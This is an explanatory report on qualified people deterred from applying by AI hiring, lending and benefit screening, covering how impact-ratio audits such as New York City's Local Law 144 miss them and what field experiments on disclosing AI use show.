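# People deterred from applying by AI screening, and why outcome data miss them

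## How people go missing from the data

Employers, lenders and public agencies use automated systems to screen applicants. These systems may score a CV, rate a recorded interview, estimate whether a borrower will repay, or flag a benefit claim for checking. Some use recent AI models, while others use older statistical scores or simple rules written into software. People checking whether the screening is fair usually start with outcome data, which record whether submitted applications were accepted or rejected and how the accepted people later performed.

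Screening can also change who applies. People may decide not to apply if they expect a machine to misjudge them, or if they find the process too long or intrusive. A deterred applicant is someone who wants a job, loan or benefit and qualifies for it, but does not apply because of how the organisation screens applications. The organisation never accepts or rejects deterred applicants, so its outcome data do not include them.

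### Equal selection rates, unequal chances

Suppose two groups of job seekers, A and B, each include 1,000 people qualified for a job at one employer. These 2,000 people are the eligible pool, which is everyone who qualifies and could have applied, whether or not they did. The applicant pool is the smaller set who applied.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible pool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
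| Applicants | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Selected | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Selected, as a share of applicants | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Selected, as a share of the eligible pool | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The 1.0 in the fourth row is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. This is the standard US measure of whether a selection procedure disadvantages one group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, explains the calculation in its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. The employer divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, divides each group's rate by the highest rate, and looks for ratios well below 1. In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants, so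 the rates are 60% and 30% and the ratio is 0.5.

Under the four-fifths rule, possible discrimination is indicated when one group's selection rate, divided by that of the group with the highest rate, is below 0.8. This rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. In one EEOC example, an arrest-record check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, but the agency would still find adverse impact because the check disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often and the figures cover large numbers of people. If an employer instead picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but the agency would draw no conclusion from so few hires.

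The rule's legal basis is now uncertain. It rests on disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal statute on job discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review cautions that the agency's regulatory agenda states its intent and does not change existing law. Outside the Guidelines, New York City's compulsory bias audits use the same ratio to check whether hiring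 tools select or score groups at different rates.

By that arithmetic the employer in the table has a perfect result, yet a qualified person in group B is half as likely to get the job as one in group A. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) call the population used to calculate a fairness measure the reference population, and they argue that the choice of population needs defending. Their crude example is a firm that "women candidates know not to apply to". Years of discriminatory hiring have reduced the number of women who apply, so the firm can look fair when an auditor compares its hires with the people who still do.

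*Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (2020) simulates a market in which only some institutions follow a fairness policy. In the simplest version, applicants choose institutions without regard to policy. In another, one group leans towards the institutions that comply and the other group leans away from them. In the most responsive version, applicants learn their chances over successive rounds and move until both kinds of institution offer their group the same chance of acceptance. The simulation shows that this sorting could happen, but not how much of it happens in a real labour market. Simulated applicants who avoid one institution apply to another, and a real person missing from one employer's records may well be in another's.

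An auditor doesn't start with the figure of 1,000 for the eligible pool, and must decide whether the pool should cover qualified people in the same town or everyone who applies for similar work anywhere. Fawkes and colleagues say there is no universal answer, since the right population depends on what the model is for and where the organisation will use it. A ratio of 0.5 across the eligible pool does not prove that screening kept anyone away, because Group B may live further from the workplace or prefer other work.

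### Who is missing, and who leaves a trace

Of the 1,000 qualified people in group B, 950 do not get the job. Suppose the employer rejects 200 of them, 100 start the application but don't finish it, 200 want the job but don't apply because of the screening, 250 never hear of the opening, and 200 know about it but would rather do something else.

The 200 rejected people are easy to count because the employer has their names, their scores and the date of the refusal. Every standard measure of fairness includes them.

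The hundred people who leave midway are drop-outs. They often leave a partial trace, such as a half-filled form, an account with no submission or an expired invitation to a recorded interview. Nobody can study that trace unless the employer, or the vendor that runs the application site, keeps it. The EEOC tells employers to keep the record, but it treats a person who voluntarily withdraws at any stage, formally or informally, as no longer an applicant when computing adverse impact. If all hundred leave when they reach an automated interview, and nobody in group A does, then counting them means the employer has selected 50 of the 350 people in group B who began. That is 14.3%, against 20% in group A, so the ratio drops from 1.0 to 0.71, below the four-fifths line, although the hires are the same.

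The 200 deterred people leave no record, or at most an anonymous visit to the job advertisement. The 250 who never heard of the opening leave no record either. The employer cannot use its files to tell these two sets of people apart, or to tell either from the 200 who did not want the job. But they call for different responses. Wider advertising reaches people who never heard of a job. It does not help people who read the advertisement, saw how the employer would assess them and closed the page, and it may even add to their number. So an employer who notices that few people from group B apply knows that something is wrong before the application stage, but does not yet know what it is.

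The Guidelines themselves allow a gap smaller than one-fifth to count as adverse impact where an employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately" by race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). But they give no method for counting the people discouraged. The four steps take the number of applicants as given, so an investigator who suspects discouragement has to bring evidence from elsewhere.

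### The decision to apply

Why would someone who wants a job or a loan, and qualifies for it, stay away? One inequality covers most of the answer. A person applies if

*perceived chance of success × value of success > application cost*

where the application cost is the time, money, stress or risk that applying imposes whatever the result. The idea comes from the economics of small-business lending. Kon and Storey (2003) used it to define the discouraged borrower, a person or firm that wants credit but does not apply because they expect a refusal. Their paper concerns banks and has nothing to do with modern AI, but the reasoning carries over to any organisation that screens.

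In the basic model of discouragement that Ladeira (2023) describes in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, borrowers know they are creditworthy, but banks have only partial information and sometimes refuse good borrowers. Applying also takes time and money that borrowers never get back, and they have to go through the discomfort of sharing private details. Creditworthy people stay away only when banks make these mistakes and applying is a burden. If banks never made mistakes, good borrowers would be sure of getting the loan and would apply whenever it was worth the paperwork. Even borrowers who expected a refusal would lose nothing by trying if applying took no time or money and caused no discomfort.

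In the extended version, banks no longer make errors, but borrowers are unsure of themselves. If a good borrower thinks she will be judged a bad one with probability *f*, her perceived chance of success is 1 − *f*. An application cost of *K* then becomes an effective cost of *K*/(1 − *f*). If applying takes $100 worth of effort, her effective cost is $200 when she rates her chance at 50% and $1,000 when she rates it at 10%. Applying is worthwhile only if the loan is worth more than the effective cost, which is the inequality above with both sides divided by 1 − *f*.

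It follows that cheaper applications should bring in more borrowers, and more accurate screening should bring in more good borrowers. Ladeira reports that studies of firms support both predictions. But the second does not always hold in Kon and Storey's model, where discouragement peaks when banks have some information about borrowers but not perfect information. A lender who knows almost nothing and buys a mediocre scoring tool could therefore discourage more good borrowers than before.

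AI screening can raise or lower each term. Imagine an accountant who rates her chance of getting a certain job at 10%. The job is worth $2,000 more to her than whatever she would find otherwise, and applying costs her $150 in time and trouble. Her expected gain is $200, so she applies. A driver considers a different job with the same value and cost, but he rates his chance at 6%. His expected gain is $120, so he does not apply. The employers then bring in AI screening.

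| Term that changes | Keeps the accountant away | Brings the driver in |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance | Falls from 10% to 6%: $120 gain, $150 cost | Rises from 6% to 9%: $180 gain, $150 cost |
| Value of success | Falls from $2,000 to $1,400: $140 gain, $150 cost | Rises from $2,000 to $3,000: $180 gain, $150 cost |
| Application cost | Rises from $150 to $250: $200 gain, $250 cost | Falls from $150 to $100: $120 gain, $100 cost |

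AI screening can change how people judge their chance of success. The accountant has a two-year gap in her CV and believes that software rejects CVs with gaps. The driver believes that human recruiters have been turning him down because of his name, and he trusts a program to ignore it. These beliefs can change what they do even if they are false. Such beliefs can also come from experience. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), participants describe what they took to be instant rejections by AI systems, with no way to reach a human who might consider their application in context. One said that meeting roadblocks at the very first stage "doesn't give me much hope". The participants were still job hunting, so their accounts are evidence about how people perceive their chances and don't show how many gave up.

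Applicants have more reason to be pessimistic when many employers buy screening algorithms from the same vendor. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3 million applicants whose 4 million applications all went through one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Someone with an independent 10% chance at each of ten employers has a 65% chance of at least one success. If all ten decisions were always the same, that chance would be only 10%. Real decisions fall between these extremes, and the more correlated they are, the more sensible it is to give up after a few rejections. Because the study uses outcome data, it cannot show how many people gave up.

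A screen's accuracy also affects whether people apply, and it can encourage them to do so. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens candidates with a machine-learning classifier and then requires everyone who passes to take a reliable but costly test, such as a trial period. Candidates do not know whether they would pass the screen or the test, but they know the classifier's precision for people like them, which is the share of those passing the screen who are qualified. If getting the job is worth 1 and the test costs the candidate *c*, the best rule is to apply when precision is at least *c*.

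From this they derive accuracy thresholds that depend on the share of a group's candidates who are qualified. When the test costs half of what the job is worth, members of a group apply if the classifier's accuracy for that group is at least one minus the qualified share. So 50% accuracy is enough for a group in which half the candidates are qualified, but 70% is needed for a group in which 30% are. A classifier that is right 60% of the time for both groups therefore attracts everyone in the first group and deters everyone in the second, including the 30% who would have passed the test. At 75% accuracy, both groups apply. The paper finds that, under mild conditions, a firm that understands this can decide for each group whether its members will apply at all. This result is theoretical and assumes that candidates read published statistics and calculate correctly, but it does show that equal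 accuracy across groups does not prevent unequal deterrence.

The two models also differ in when the burden falls, which the designer of a hiring process can change. Kon and Storey's borrowers bear it whatever the outcome, so the fear of a wrongful refusal deters good ones. In the model of Horowitz and colleagues, only people who pass the screen bear it, and the prospect of passing wrongly and then failing an expensive test deters people from applying. An hour-long recorded interview that every applicant must complete before a human reads anything fits Kon and Storey's model. *Better Together* (2025) credits Koren (2024) with the finding that a screening gatekeeper changes both who applies and who completes the application, so the same device can deter some people from applying and lead others to drop out.

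The evidence on the value of success is mostly about attitudes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Some of them may think less of such an employer, which lowers the value of the job, while others may expect to be rejected, and both groups would give the same survey answer. People who say they would not want to apply may also still do so if they need the money. For a job seeker who sees AI screening as a sign of a modern, well-run firm, it could even raise the value of the job.

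The burden of applying is the most tangible of the three. Automated screening can increase it by requiring extra tests, a camera, or documents in a format the software accepts, or reduce it by replacing a trip to an office with a ten-minute form. In credit, applying can also harm the applicant's record. Ladeira notes that a lender's formal credit check often lowers the applicant's score slightly and can stay on the file for up to 36 months, whether or not the applicant gets the loan.

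### When staying away is a harm

Some deterred applicants have lost nothing. If the accountant would certainly have been refused, staying away saved her $150 worth of trouble and the employer a file to read. Some economists see discouragement in lending this way. Han, Fraser and Storey (2009), in *Are good or bad borrowers discouraged from applying for loans?*, found that riskier US small businesses were more likely to be discouraged, and took this as a sign that borrowers ration themselves efficiently. Among US households, however, Ladeira estimates that 44% of discouraged borrowers would likely have got a credit card had they applied.

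The efficiency argument assumes that applicants' beliefs about their chances are accurate. Suppose the accountant's true chance is 10% but she believes it is 6%. Applying costs her $150 and is worth $200 at her true chance, but only $120 at the chance she believes she has, so she mistakenly doesn't apply. Better information would lead her to apply.

The fact that an applicant would have been refused anyway is reassuring only if the refusal would have been deserved. If a qualified applicant correctly foresees that the tool would wrongly reject her, staying away is sensible. But she has still lost a fair hearing, and the data now lack a wrongful rejection that an auditor might have found. A biased tool with a bad enough reputation would therefore produce outcome data that look fairer than those of a biased tool whose victims keep applying.

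How much is lost then depends on what the organisation is handing out. An employer with 150 vacancies still fills all 150 when some people are deterred from applying, so the number of people employed does not change. In the example at the start, if 500 people from group B had applied instead of 250, and the employer had selected at equal rates, each group would have received 75 jobs. Because the other 250 stayed away, group B loses 25 jobs and group A gains them. The harm is to the people who lose those jobs, and also to the quality of the work if they would have done it better than those who replace them.

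Lenders do not have a fixed number of loans to make. When a creditworthy person does not apply, the lender may make one fewer loan, and both sides miss a deal that would have suited them.

The loss is clearest with benefits, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money and an unclaimed share doesn't go to another claimant. Researchers call the failure of entitled people to claim non-take-up. Suppose the 1,000 qualified people in each group were instead entitled to $200 a month, 500 claimed in group A and 250 in group B, and the agency paid every claim. The approval rate would be 100% for both groups and the impact ratio would be 1.0, but group B would go without $150,000 a month and group A without $100,000. Some of the people who didn't claim will not have heard of the benefit, and some will have decided that the form was not worth the trouble. Either way, each goes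 without $200 a month, which the agency's accounts show as money it did not have to spend.

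## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for many of the automated tools they use to screen job applicants. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, calls it the first law in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

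### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or rank candidates, but only if the output weighs heavily in the decision. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement. The law does not cover a recruiter who treats a CV score as one of several equal factors, or a program that only transcribes interviews. It can cover an early screening tool even if a person makes the final choice.

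The auditor must have had no part in building or using the tool, and no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

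Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice names the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explains how to request an alternative process, though the employer need not offer one. Employers can put the notice in the job advertisement, where it may affect who applies.

### Where the calculation leaves people out

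DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that screens CVs and schedules interviews. The tool selects 667 of the 1,390 men who applied (48%) and 555 of the 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor then repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, the lowest ratio, and the only one below 0.8, is 0.789 for Native American women. Only 17 of them applied, under 1% of the total, so the auditor could have omitted their ratio. The summary would still have to justify the omission and give the number who applied and their selection rate.

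The auditor first counts applicants, which sets the denominator. Under DCWP's rule, a person counts as a candidate only after applying for a particular job in the form the employer asks for. A woman who read the notice and closed the page is not one of the 1,181. On a plain reading, neither is a woman who began the form but did not submit it. DCWP describes its calculation as consistent with the federal Guidelines, but the formula has no counterpart to their provision on employers who discourage applicants. The law also excludes tools that search CV banks, contact possible candidates or invite applications, because the people these tools find or contact have not yet applied.

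For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The result depends on who applied, because when people don't apply, their absence changes both the median and the size of their own group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 potential applicants, one at every score from 1 to 100. If everyone applies, half of each group scores above the median and the impact ratio is 1.0. If the 25 highest scorers in group B do not apply, the median falls to 44. Now 56% of group A and 41% of the remaining 75 people in group B score above it, so the ratio is 0.74. If the 25 lowest scorers in group B do not apply instead, group A has the lower rate and the ratio is 0.75. The tool treats the two groups identically in all three cases. An auditor could therefore blame a tool for a gap caused by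 who applied, or pass a biased tool because the people it would have scored lowest did not apply.

### Applicants whose group nobody recorded

DCWP's example also leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. In real audits the gap is often larger. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. Even on the published figures, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

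To see how much the gaps could matter, the researchers took each group in turn and assumed that every applicant with missing data belonged to it. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The researchers calculated the lower figure as if the tool had rejected all *x* people, and the upper figure as if it had selected them all. They then divided both by the published selection rate of the most selected group.

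In DCWP's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.84. If all 250 applicants with missing data were Black and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 170 of 640, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27. By the same method, 70% of the ratios in the real audits that disclosed how many people had missing data could have been below 0.8.

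Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Under that assumption, about 38 of the 250 people in DCWP's example would be Black. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77, still below the four-fifths threshold.

All 250 of these people applied, so none was deterred. The tool assessed them, and the employer can look up what happened to each one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend counting how many of them the tool selected, which would narrow the range. But an auditor does not know how many people were deterred or how the tool would have scored them, and so has no value of *x* to put into the formula. The study shows a smaller and better documented version of the same problem, and even there the missing information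 can determine whether a tool appears to pass.

DCWP does not let auditors infer people's race or sex when that information is missing. If the records are insufficient for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which is any data that did not come from using the tool on real candidates. Auditors did so in 16% of the 44 reports. In some of those, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results had no connection to anyone who applied.

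### Four million applications to one vendor

The rule also lets an auditor combine records from several employers, and DCWP does not require that those employers were hiring for the same kind of job. Bommasani and Bana studied data on 3 million applicants from the vendor pymetrics and found that combining records this way can hide large differences.

Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above a threshold. The data cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law. They include applicants from many countries.

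| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

When all positions are combined, every group's ratio is well above 0.8. The last column is based on each position separately. A position counts as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. If the models had recommended everyone at the rate of the most selected group in positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

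Averages can conceal this because opposite differences cancel out. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs and another 100 from each apply for finance jobs. A vendor's models recommend 40 people from group A and 60 from group B for the warehouse jobs, and the reverse for the finance jobs. The ratio is 0.67 for each job but 1.0 for the two together. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Bana used the same two jobs to explain the finding and added that the vendor's published audits had used combined figures and showed no measurable bias.

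One vendor's tools can also lead several firms to reject the same person. In the data, 42 of the models were used by more than one company. Pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for 330 days, so someone who applies to two firms with the same model in that period gets the same score twice. Few people in the data did that, and most of the repeated rejection came from different models that scored the same gameplay similarly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four.

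For comparison, Bommasani and Bana looked at an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was about as expected if each company had decided independently. The comparison suggests that the shared vendor caused the difference but does not prove it, because the two datasets cover different jobs and countries.

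To estimate how people would have fared in jobs they never applied for, the researchers had pymetrics run the stored gameplay of 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But when simulated applicants applied only to jobs connected with their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Real applicants submitted an average of 1.24 applications to positions screened by pymetrics.

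This audit is far better than the one New York law requires, and it produces results for applications that nobody made. But everyone in the simulation had applied somewhere and played the games. The researchers also removed applications without a score, so someone who opened the games and gave up would not appear in their results. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they do. That would help employers find good candidates whom the tool rejects, but only among those who applied.

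Bommasani and Bana suggest that repeated rejection may discourage people from looking for work and lead some to leave the labour force, but they do not test this. Their records could show whether a rejected applicant applied through the same vendor again, but someone who did not may have given up, found a job or applied through a different vendor. A researcher would need to follow people beyond the vendor's records, for example with a survey, to distinguish these cases.

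If rejection has this effect, it could improve later audit results. Suppose a tool selects 50 of every 100 applicants from group A and 40 of every 100 from group B, so the ratio is 0.8. If 20 of the 60 people it would reject from group B stop applying, the tool selects 40 of the remaining 80, and the ratio rises to 1.0 even though nobody in group B has gained a job.

### Compliance and enforcement

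Few employers seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report they cite. The law may not cover much of that software.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer has broken the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring decisions enough to be covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named for. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample too, and may not represent the tools that employers use.

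Compliance is patchy even among employers that publish audits. They must disclose the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86% of the audits. The law also requires a new audit every year while the tool is in use, yet the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Penalties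 can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

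Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones, but the formula would still count only people who applied. People deterred from applying would also have little to complain about under Local Law 144, because an employer that posts a proper notice and audit has complied even if a qualified person reads them and decides not to apply.

### Why a narrow audit may still be worth having

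There is a good case for counting only applicants, because an employer has records of the people who applied but no list of the qualified people who did not. If the law required a selection rate across the eligible pool, each auditor would have to estimate that pool, and an employer could choose the auditor whose estimate was most favorable. Auditors already disagree about the current, simpler formula. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

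Outsiders can also check whether employers comply with a narrow duty. The Comptroller's staff read documents that employers had to make public and found faults that DCWP had missed. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their ranges because the rule makes employers disclose how many applicants have no recorded group. Before the law, employers could keep all these figures private. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

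This defence applies to the duty to publish, but not to some of the claims companies make about the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". No ratio based on submitted applications could establish that, and the vendor's public summary did not give the number of applicants in each group.

Besides being used to calculate the ratio, those numbers can help show whether a group is applying less than expected. If an employer reports that 1,390 men and 1,181 women applied, someone can compare those figures with the number of qualified men and women who live within reach of the job. A shortfall would not reveal its cause, but it would give an investigator a reason to look for one. The comparison works only if the figures cover one employer and one kind of job. If an auditor combines applications for warehouse jobs in one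 city with those for finance jobs in another, there is no single eligible pool to compare them with.

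## Telling job seekers that AI will match or assess them

Experiments can help show why people don't apply. Researchers take a list of people who could apply for a real job and tell only a randomly chosen group of them that the employer uses AI. Because the choice is random, a large difference in how many people apply very probably comes from the message. The researchers also know who they wrote to, so they can count the people who never answered.

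These experiments measure the disclosure effect, the change in behaviour caused by telling people about AI rather than by the tool itself. In experiments with real jobs, the effect was smaller than the huge one the 2023 Pew survey suggests, and in one experiment women and men reacted in opposite ways.

### Students invited to short-term jobs

Sarah Bana and Kevin Boudreau ran the largest of these experiments. The current version of their paper, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, covers 4,562 job seekers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI had done the matching than when they credited a human or gave no source.

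*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, an earlier draft by Bana and Boudreau (2023), explains the design. The job seekers were students at a US university, mostly undergraduates, and the jobs were short projects paid by the hour. For each of eight jobs, the employer chose keywords, and software found students with those words in their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers then emailed these students to suggest that they apply. About a third of the emails attributed the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, a third attributed it to the employer, and the rest gave no source. Both attributions were true, since every match came from the employer's keywords and the software's search, so the quality of the recommendation was the same in all three groups.

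The researchers recorded whether each student clicked on the link to the job, and 8.2% did. Crediting AI lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points, which means it turned away about 23 of every 1,000 students. Crediting the employer changed the rate by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. The draft reports the AI result as a 28% fall, but that figure is 2.3 divided by an average that includes the AI group. Students who saw no source must have clicked at a rate of about 9%, which makes the fall about 26%, in line with the current version. A click shows only interest, so some of the students turned away might never have finished an application anyway.

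The average also combines jobs with different results. Crediting AI lowered the click rate by 6.5 points for a strategy job but made almost no difference for a software development job, which had the most invited students.

Bana and Boudreau argue that the source of a recommendation mattered, even for the same job, because students were working out what AI implied about their chances. One consideration is match quality, because a recommendation is encouraging only if the student trusts whoever made it. Another is what information was used, since a student whose best work does not appear in her profile might expect a manager to know about it but a keyword search to miss it. Students may also have thought about how many people they would compete with, since software can invite far more people than a busy manager can.

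Expected competition alone could have a large effect. Suppose a student assumes that everyone invited has an equal chance at one job, which is worth $2,000 to her. If she thinks a manager invited 20 people, her chance is 5% and applying is worth up to $100 of effort. If she thinks an algorithm invited 200 people, her chance is 0.5% and applying is worth up to $10 of effort, so she may not apply even if she likes AI. Bana and Boudreau point out that effects of this kind may persist, whereas dislike of AI may fade as people get used to it.

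This explanation has changed since the 2023 draft, which gave more weight to algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on algorithms) and the fear of competition. The draft rejected the idea that students thought AI made worse matches, because AI deterred students in the most suitable fields as much as the others. The current version includes match quality among the reasons. The draft also found that the result came mainly from students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), while the current version finds the patterns strongest among people with STEM backgrounds.

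Both findings could be true, because the answer depends on the comparison. These are the draft's figures for the change in click rate, in percentage points, compared with giving no source:

| | STEM students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Email credits the employer | +1.8 | −2.8 |
| Email credits AI | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Difference between the two | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Mentioning AI put off non-STEM students more than STEM students when compared with naming no source, but it put off STEM students more when compared with naming a human source. Only the 4.8-point fall is clearly larger than chance would produce, so it is still unclear which students react most strongly.

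An audit based on outcome data would have missed all of this. New York's law would not have required an audit or a notice for a tool that only finds people and invites them to apply.

### Candidates approached by a public employer

Public employers also use AI to find candidates. *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (Keppeler, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,000 people, designed with a public organisation. Keppeler registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result. As in the student experiment, the employer's side approached candidates first. Disclosing the use of AI reduced candidates' interest in the offer by more than chance would plausibly explain.

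Keppeler separates this disclosure effect from the deployment effect, his term for the efficiency gained by using the tool. In an exploratory analysis, the AI could predict how well the organisation's managers thought a candidate fitted the job. So a tool can predict managers' judgements and still leave them with fewer candidates to consider. A tool that learns to predict those judgements will also reproduce the managers' mistakes, so matching them doesn't prove that it is accurate.

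*No Thanks, Dear AI!* concerns people whom an employer contacts, who may not be looking for a new job. Ignoring an unexpected offer takes very little effort, so even a mild dislike of AI could be enough to make them ignore it. A person who has been out of work for months may react quite differently to the same sentence about AI.

### Web developers assessed by AI

The people in the third experiment had already decided to apply. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web development job across the United States in late 2021. They received CVs from 726 people, about three-quarters of them men, and invited everyone to an online interview with five questions, to be answered in 50 to 150 typed words each. Each invitation stated, at random, that either AI software or an "in-person hiring team" would evaluate the answers.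 The questions and the website were otherwise the same for both groups.

| Share who completed the interview | Hiring team named | AI named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.6% | 69.4% | +17.8 points |
| Men | 60.4% | 47.7% | −12.7 points |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. Its introduction gives a rise of about 30 points for women relative to men, which is the sum of the two changes. The gap between women and men under the AI notice was 21.7 points.

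An employer that looked only at the overall completion rate would have noticed little difference. The rate was 58.3% with a hiring team and 52.5% with AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was small because the rise among women partly offset the fall among men. The researchers found no sign that the AI notice changed the quality of the applicants who finished.

The people who left were drop-outs, whom the EEOC's guidance no longer counts as applicants. If the employer hired the same share of women and men from those who finished, the impact ratio would be 1.0 under either notice. If an auditor instead counted everyone who sent a CV, the ratio would be 0.85 for women when the notice named a hiring team, and 0.69 for men when it named AI. The second ratio is below the four-fifths line solely because of a sentence in an email.

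The estimate for women is imprecise because only about 50 received the AI notice, judging by the published percentages. The true effect could plausibly be a rise of between 2 and 34 points. The estimate for men is more precise, with a plausible fall of about 4 to 22 points.

To find out why women and men reacted differently, the researchers surveyed 129 people in the US tech workforce. Women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a human hiring team than from AI, while men expected no difference. Both sexes thought AI meant more competing applicants, and neither saw it as much of a sign of the job's value. Women may therefore have expected fairer treatment to make up for the extra competition, while men saw no such benefit. The researchers also suggest that some men may be confident of charming a human recruiter, but they did not test this.

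They also surveyed the applicants who finished. Among the women, concern about bias was about the same whether they expected a human or an AI to assess them. This fits the idea that the women most worried about human bias had already left. But only 98 women finished, so the survey could have missed a real difference.

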